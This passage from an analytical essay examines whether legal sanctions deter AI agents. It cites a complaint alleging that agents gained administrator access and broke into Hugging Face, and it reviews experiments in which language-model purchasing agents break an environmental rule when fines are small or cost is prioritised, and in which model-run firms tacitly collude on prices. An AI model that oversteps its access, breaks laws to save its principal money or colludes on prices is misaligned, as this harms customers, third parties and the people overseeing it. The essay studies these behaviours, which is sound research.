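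OpenAI's own account emphasizes safety. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August that the whole field would need shared standards but that the company would "act unilaterally in the meantime". A safety policy can bind a company without outside pressure, although OpenAI's decision to rewrite its rules suggests that the old ones had not settled what to do. Like Knight, OpenAI also had a selfish reason to be careful. California alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company itself.

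Any of these motives would have led to a pause in August, so the pause is not evidence for one over another. The behaviour of other developers is slightly more informative. Anthropic and Google disclosed similar incidents after OpenAI did, according to Business Today. A company that feared only liability would often stay silent, particularly since Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own published reports against it. The disclosures therefore point towards concern for reputation or a real commitment to safety. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, and a company that expects investigators to find out about an incident anyway may disclose it to limit its liability.

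Comparing developers that had similar incidents but faced different laws would be more useful. If those with little to fear from American courts paused for as long as OpenAI did, liability would look like a less important reason for the pause. Internal documents could also help, as they did with DuPont. If either case against OpenAI gets far enough, the messages its executives and lawyers exchanged in July and August may show how much they talked about being sued.

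## Whether AI agents and ownerless organizations respond to sanctions

OpenAI's executives could weigh the risk of a lawsuit before they tested their agents, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had nothing of their own to lose. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that AI agents lack people's innate fear of punishment, so developers should build them to obey the law.

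Even if AI agents do not fear punishment, a sanction can still influence the person or organization an agent acts for, provided a court can find one. It may also influence the agent through its task, because software that tries to save a company money may avoid fines just as it avoids expensive suppliers.

### Agents built to obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues focus mainly on high-stakes uses of AI agents, such as government work, where they want an agent to be loyal to its principal but refuse illegal orders. Legal duties now fall on human beings, even when the law regulates companies. O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on the agents themselves, a change they compare to the invention of corporate personhood.

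Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a short list of rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read statutes in ordinary language with some reliability. They expect future agents to find the law that applies, keep up with changes to it and consult lawyers in hard cases.

If an AI agent obeyed the law even when it faced no threat of punishment, it would hardly matter that courts move more slowly than organizations, except for conduct so new that no court had ruled on it.

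But someone has to make developers build law-following agents, because many customers may prefer an agent that saves money to one that refuses orders. A statute could require developers to sell only these, but some would comply only to avoid a penalty. The statute would therefore still rely partly on deterring companies that have assets and plan months ahead.

Vague laws are another difficulty, because many legal duties depend on what is "reasonable". An agent would be of little use if it refused whenever it was unsure, but it would obey the law only in form if it settled every doubt in its principal's favour.

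### Principals that a court cannot reach

A simpler answer is to deter the agent's principal, as the threat of lawsuits deters the scooter company. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that liability gives developers and users some reason to keep their agents within the law, and they offer their proposal as a complement to it. They think liability is seriously weakened in government, where immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. They also warn that AI agents may carry out unlawful orders that human employees would refuse, so replacing government staff with agents would remove a safeguard.

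Outside government, an AI agent may have no principal to sue. The law professor Lynn LoPucki described the extreme case in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). Building on work by Shawn Bayern, he argued that a person can put software in control of a limited liability company, which can then own property and sign contracts with no human in charge. He expected such entities to have their greatest advantage over human-controlled organizations in crime and terrorism. He also thought governments would struggle to regulate them, because registration authorities often don't know who controls a company, and a company can quickly move to a more permissive jurisdiction.

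The Ooki DAO case came fairly close to this, although people were still involved. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group whose members vote with digital tokens on how to run shared software. Ooki's software let people make leveraged trades in digital currencies. Its founders first ran it through a company, bZeroX, and handed control to the token holders in 2021. In September 2022 the company and its two founders agreed to pay the CFTC $250,000, and the agency sued the DAO.

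The DAO had no office or officers, so a federal judge in California let the agency deliver the lawsuit through a chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. The DAO never answered. In June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay about $644,000, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

The case took less than nine months, compared with a median of 33.7 months for cases that go to trial, partly because a defendant who never appears cannot delay the proceedings. Collecting the money is harder, because most of the token holders are anonymous and the agency can collect only from assets it can find. The founders were identifiable and had bank accounts, and the settlement suggests that people who hand an organization over to software or token holders can still be liable.

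An organization with no people would in some ways be easier to deter. It would not retire or change jobs, so it would not ignore a payment due in ten years, as a departing manager might. It would have to buy computing power from companies that have assets and addresses. If a court could seize its accounts, its software might take a fine into account as carefully as a company's lawyers do. That depends on whether software responds to a fine on the money it manages, which researchers began to test in 2026.

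### A purchasing agent and a fine

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as a company's purchasing assistant. The assistant had to recommend one of five sellers of printer toner. The cheapest charged $2,800 and delivered in two days. The cheapest seller with ISO 14001, an international certificate for environmental management, charged $5,200 and delivered in seven. When the instructions mentioned no rule, no model recommended a certified seller in more than 8% of trials.

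The researchers then told the assistant about a state environmental rule for purchases above $1,000. One version commanded the company to use certified sellers. A softer version only reported that the state had enacted a regulation, and the softest added that the company did not have to follow it. The researchers combined each version with four levels of enforcement: no mention of a penalty, a $2,400 fine with an audit "unlikely but possible", a $4,800 fine with an audit "possible", and a $7,200 fine with an audit "likely". They ran each combination 25 times per model.

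Obeying the rule cost the company $2,400 more than breaking it, before any fine. Okamoto and colleagues took the three descriptions of the audit to mean odds of roughly 20%, 50% and 80%, which gives expected fines of $480, $2,400 and $5,760. An agent that sought only to minimize the company's costs would therefore break the rule when the fine was small, be indifferent when it was medium, and obey when it was large.

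The table gives the average share of trials in which the models obeyed, with equal weight for each model.

| How the instructions put the rule | No fine mentioned | Small, unlikely fine | Medium, possible fine | Large, likely fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a command | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| As a report that the rule exists | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| As a report that the rule is optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

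Large fines worked much as economic theory predicts. When the fine was large, ten of the twelve models obeyed the command every time, and the other two did so in more than 90% of trials. But the models often obeyed even when doing so did not save money. The command alone, with no stated penalty, raised compliance from almost nothing to 98%. The models also usually obeyed when the fine was too small to make obeying worthwhile financially.

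The most surprising result is that a small fine could reduce compliance. When the rule was worded as a report, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, obeyed it in 93% of trials with no fine and 40% with the small one. When the rule was worded as a command, Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it in 100% of trials with no fine and 34% with the small one. The small fine reduced Kimi's compliance with the command only from 100% to 93%, and Gemini mostly ignored the reported rule even without a fine. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B obeyed as often with the small fine as without it under both wordings.

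With only 25 trials per combination, any single rate could easily be off by ten percentage points. The researchers turned off Kimi's reasoning mode, which works through a problem before answering, because it had cut some answers short in early trials. Most of the twelve models were open ones that companies can run themselves, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

### When a fine becomes a price

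Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop to the result of a study of day-care centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. When the centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. Holmes's bad man likewise saw little difference between a fine and a tax. On this view, an agent told of a small fine treats the duty as a cost and judges that cost to be low.

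The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the averages. When the researchers added a fine to the reported rule, they also removed a remark that the legal department wanted the assistant to be aware of the rule, so part of the fall from 70% to 45% may come from that edit. The command is a cleaner test because the researchers kept its wording and added only the lines about enforcement. Compliance with it fell from 98% to 84%, and three models, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 and GLM 4.7 Flash, account for about four fifths of the fall.

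The models that faced the small fine were also told that an audit was unlikely. Each step up in enforcement raised both the chance of an audit and the size of the fine, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The models may have reacted less to the small fine than to the sign that nobody took the rule seriously, much as car owners in Říčany paid less promptly when their tickets came late.

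When the instructions described the rule as optional, even the small fine raised compliance, from 15% to 34%. This fits the idea of a fine as a price, because an optional rule imposes no duty that a fine could replace, so the fine only adds a cost. For lawmakers, this implies that a weak penalty attached to a firm command may be worse than no penalty, at least for some models, and that a strong penalty is usually safe.

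### Orders from inside the company

In another test, the researchers added a note from the company's board to the reported rule. In the note, the board made cost the top priority for the year and told departments to consider fines but still choose the cheaper option when the expected fine was lower than the extra cost of obeying. With the large fine, average compliance fell from 92% to 29%. Five models complied in at most 4% of trials.

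The board had not asked for this. The fine was $7,200 and obeying cost an extra $2,400, so under the board's test the company should have obeyed if the chance of a fine was above one third. The instructions described an audit as "likely". Most of the models seem to have read the note as a general order to save money and skipped the calculation it described. The uncertified sellers also delivered faster and had better reviews, which may explain part of the result.

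Deterrence that works through an agent's task therefore has a weakness that Becker's model leaves out. The agents broke the rule even though the sanction was large enough and the company's stated policy would have respected it. A note from a manager who promised to deal with any compliance questions had a smaller effect. Average compliance under the large fine was then 54%, though three models ignored the rule entirely.

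By contrast, news of a fine raised compliance. When an employee mentioned that the company's Austin office had just paid $4,800 for a similar purchase, average compliance under the small fine rose from 45% to about 80%. Violations therefore fell by roughly 63%, close to the 64% drop that Shimshack and Ward estimated for American paper mills after a fine in the same state. The match is probably a coincidence, and the Austin fine was twice the size of the one in the assistant's instructions, but the agents, like the mills, responded to a fine for someone else's violation. The threat of bad publicity also raised compliance. With no fine mentioned, a note that local groups had criticized companies for using uncertified suppliers produced 94% compliance, compared with about 70% for the state's regulation.

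The researchers also tried a simple version of what O'Keefe and colleagues recommend by telling the assistant to follow all applicable laws regardless of what a user asked. Across nine kinds of pressure from employees, this instruction raised compliance by 76 percentage points in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast but by only 7 in GLM 4.7 Flash, made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

The models obeyed least under urgency, when an employee wrote that the office needed the toner fast and that the certified sellers were too slow. With the small fine and no instruction to follow the law, every model obeyed the reported rule in 9% of trials or fewer. With the instruction, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash always obeyed, but the next best model did so only 45% of the time. A sentence in a prompt is much weaker than training an agent to obey the law, so this result does not refute the proposal. But a company cannot rely on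 an instruction alone to make an ordinary model follow the law.

### When the principal would correct the agent

The agents in this experiment weighed a cost to their company, but would have faced no consequences themselves if it had paid the fine. Whether their mistakes matter depends partly on how the company would respond.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 such purchases a year and its agent breaks the rule in 660 of them. With the small fine, the company saves about $1.6 million and expects to pay about $320,000 in fines. An owner who cares only about profit has no reason to correct the agent, so holding the principal liable would not stop the violations.

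With the large fine, each violation costs the company $3,360 more than it saves, so the same agent would cost it about $2.2 million a year. The company would have a strong reason to choose another model, rewrite the rule as a command or remove uncertified sellers from the list. Removing them might take an afternoon, after which the agent's poor arithmetic would do no harm. The sanction would have worked through a company policy, like the scooter company's limit on brake wear.

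An organization without an owner has nobody to notice the loss and change the list. If its software misjudges a fine, as most of these models did under the board's cost policy, it will keep breaking the rule at a loss. A court could take its assets, but that would stop the organization by exhausting its resources rather than by deterring it.

The researchers collected 6,743 violations and used another language model to classify the assistants' explanations. In 96% of the violations, the assistant mentioned the rule or its enforcement before recommending a seller that broke it. A company that keeps these messages has a written record that its agent knew about the rule, which shortens detection lag for anyone with access to it. Across models, the share of violations in which the assistant never mentioned the rule ranged from 1.6% to 7.4%, and the models with the highest shares were among those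 that obeyed most often.

### Sanctions in simulated markets

The purchasing agents only read about fines. In two market simulations, researchers also took away the agents' profits.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) created a market with two firms run by language models. In every round, each firm chose how much to produce of two products, and the price of a product fell as total output rose. The firms could not talk to each other, and their instructions did not mention collusion, but they still often divided the market, with each concentrating on a different product. The researchers called collusion severe when specialization or market concentration was far above the level they calculated for competing firms.

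They compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each, using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit of the two firms | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban prohibited coordinating output and dividing the market, and warned the firms that someone might monitor their decisions. It had little effect on average, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it.

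Under the enforced rules, a program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed this system around a condition much like Becker's, p × S ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that evidence of collusion triggers a sanction, S is the discounted loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for one round.

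The system succeeded mainly by punishing firms. The firms' instructions described the possible penalties, but the system still took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. If the threat alone had been enough, most runs would have needed no fines. The firms resemble the drivers in Říčany who slowed down after getting a ticket, so this simulation offers little support for general deterrence.

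It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the fines. Every round, each firm received a notice with its status and advice on how to recover, such as producing more of both products. The researchers did not report a version with notices but no fines, which would have separated the two effects. The program also checked for specialization and concentration, which the researchers used to measure collusion, so a firm that learned to satisfy the program would automatically score well on those measures. The researchers had also adjusted the size of the sanctions in earlier trial runs, which few legislatures can do.

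Garra's simulation resembles a legal threat even less. Its damages come from Harrington's cartel model. Two firms run by DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 periods. On Garra's index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge. When the prompt stressed protecting profits, the firms ended with an average of 0.569. A warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.242, and the damages reduced it to 0.080. A different prompt, which pointed out that lower prices win customers, led to prices slightly below the competitive level even without regulation. Each figure is an average of only seven runs.

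In each period, the simulation estimated the chance of detection and the accumulated overcharge, and subtracted the expected penalty from the profit that each firm saw. The firms were not told about the damages. Garra searched their notes and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. They probably learned only that high prices earned less than before. A hidden deduction can steer software that experiments with prices, but it cannot deter anyone in advance.

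### Agents that learn to expect punishment

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, came closer to showing an agent that holds back because of the consequences. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train small language models to set prices against a rival. Some of the rivals copied the model's last price, so they soon matched any price cut. Models trained against these rivals learned to keep prices near the monopoly level.

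The punishment here came from a competitor, and it hurt customers by keeping prices high. Still, the software learned, without feeling fear, to avoid an act that would later be punished. If software can learn this from a competitor, it could presumably learn it from a regulator.

How far ahead an agent looks depends on its training. Tran and Yu normally credited each price with the profits of later periods, counting each period 10% less than the one before, in training sessions of 16 periods. Against a rival that kept undercutting it, a model trained this way learned to match the cuts, and two copies of it could then hold prices above the monopoly level. When they credited each price only with that period's profit, the same model ended near the competitive price and largely ignored its rival.

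A legal sanction could have no effect in such training. At the 10% discount rate, a loss ten periods away counts for about 35% of its value, and a loss after the session ends counts for nothing. If each period were a day, a judgment 33.7 months later would fall far outside the session. Rare penalties would also be a problem, because the models learned only from actions they tried often. They almost never tried a price war, so they never learned to start one, although it would have stopped the cheating rival and been profitable.

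A model can also learn about penalties by reading. The purchasing agents had never paid a fine, but most responded to a written sentence about one. An agent with general knowledge of the law that was trained on short-term profit might understand a distant judgment and still give it little weight. Neither the procurement experiment nor the market simulations were designed to test this.

Tran and Yu also give a reason to be careful with the simulation results. They found that prices can stay high even when no firm would punish a rival for undercutting, because the agents follow a fixed rule or misread the market. Garra and Bracale Syrnikov's team measured outcomes, so some of what they called collusion may have come from such rules or mistakes. A sanction might correct this behavior as well as real collusion, but firms that merely follow a rule are not weighing the gains of a cartel against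 the penalty.

### Delay, which no one has tested

None of these experiments varied how long the sanction took to arrive. The purchasing agents' instructions gave no date for the fine. In Bracale Syrnikov's market, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. In Garra's, the damages could not begin before period 25 and then applied in every period.

Researchers could easily extend the procurement experiment by telling the assistant that the company would pay the fine three years after the purchase. At a discount rate of 10%, the delay would reduce the present value of the medium expected fine from $2,400 to about $1,800, less than the saving from breaking the rule. It would reduce that of the large one from $5,760 to about $4,330, still more than the saving. An agent that discounts as a firm does would therefore obey less often under the medium fine and about as often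 under the large one. If compliance also fell sharply under the large fine, the agent would probably be treating delay as a sign that nobody enforces the rule.

Delay might matter for a different reason with agents that learn from results, because they may not connect a late fine to the offence. The firms in Bracale Syrnikov's market could see the last 30 rounds, and those in Garra's the last 100 periods, along with their own notes. If a fine arrived 200 periods after the offence, the agent would no longer see the prices that caused it and might blame the loss on something else. Beccaria's claim that prompt punishment ties the penalty more firmly to the crime may therefore hold for these agents, even though late tickets worked about as well as early ones on Czech drivers. Those tickets stated the offence. A court judgment does too, and once someone at the company had read it, they could copy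 the reason for it into the agent's instructions in a few minutes.
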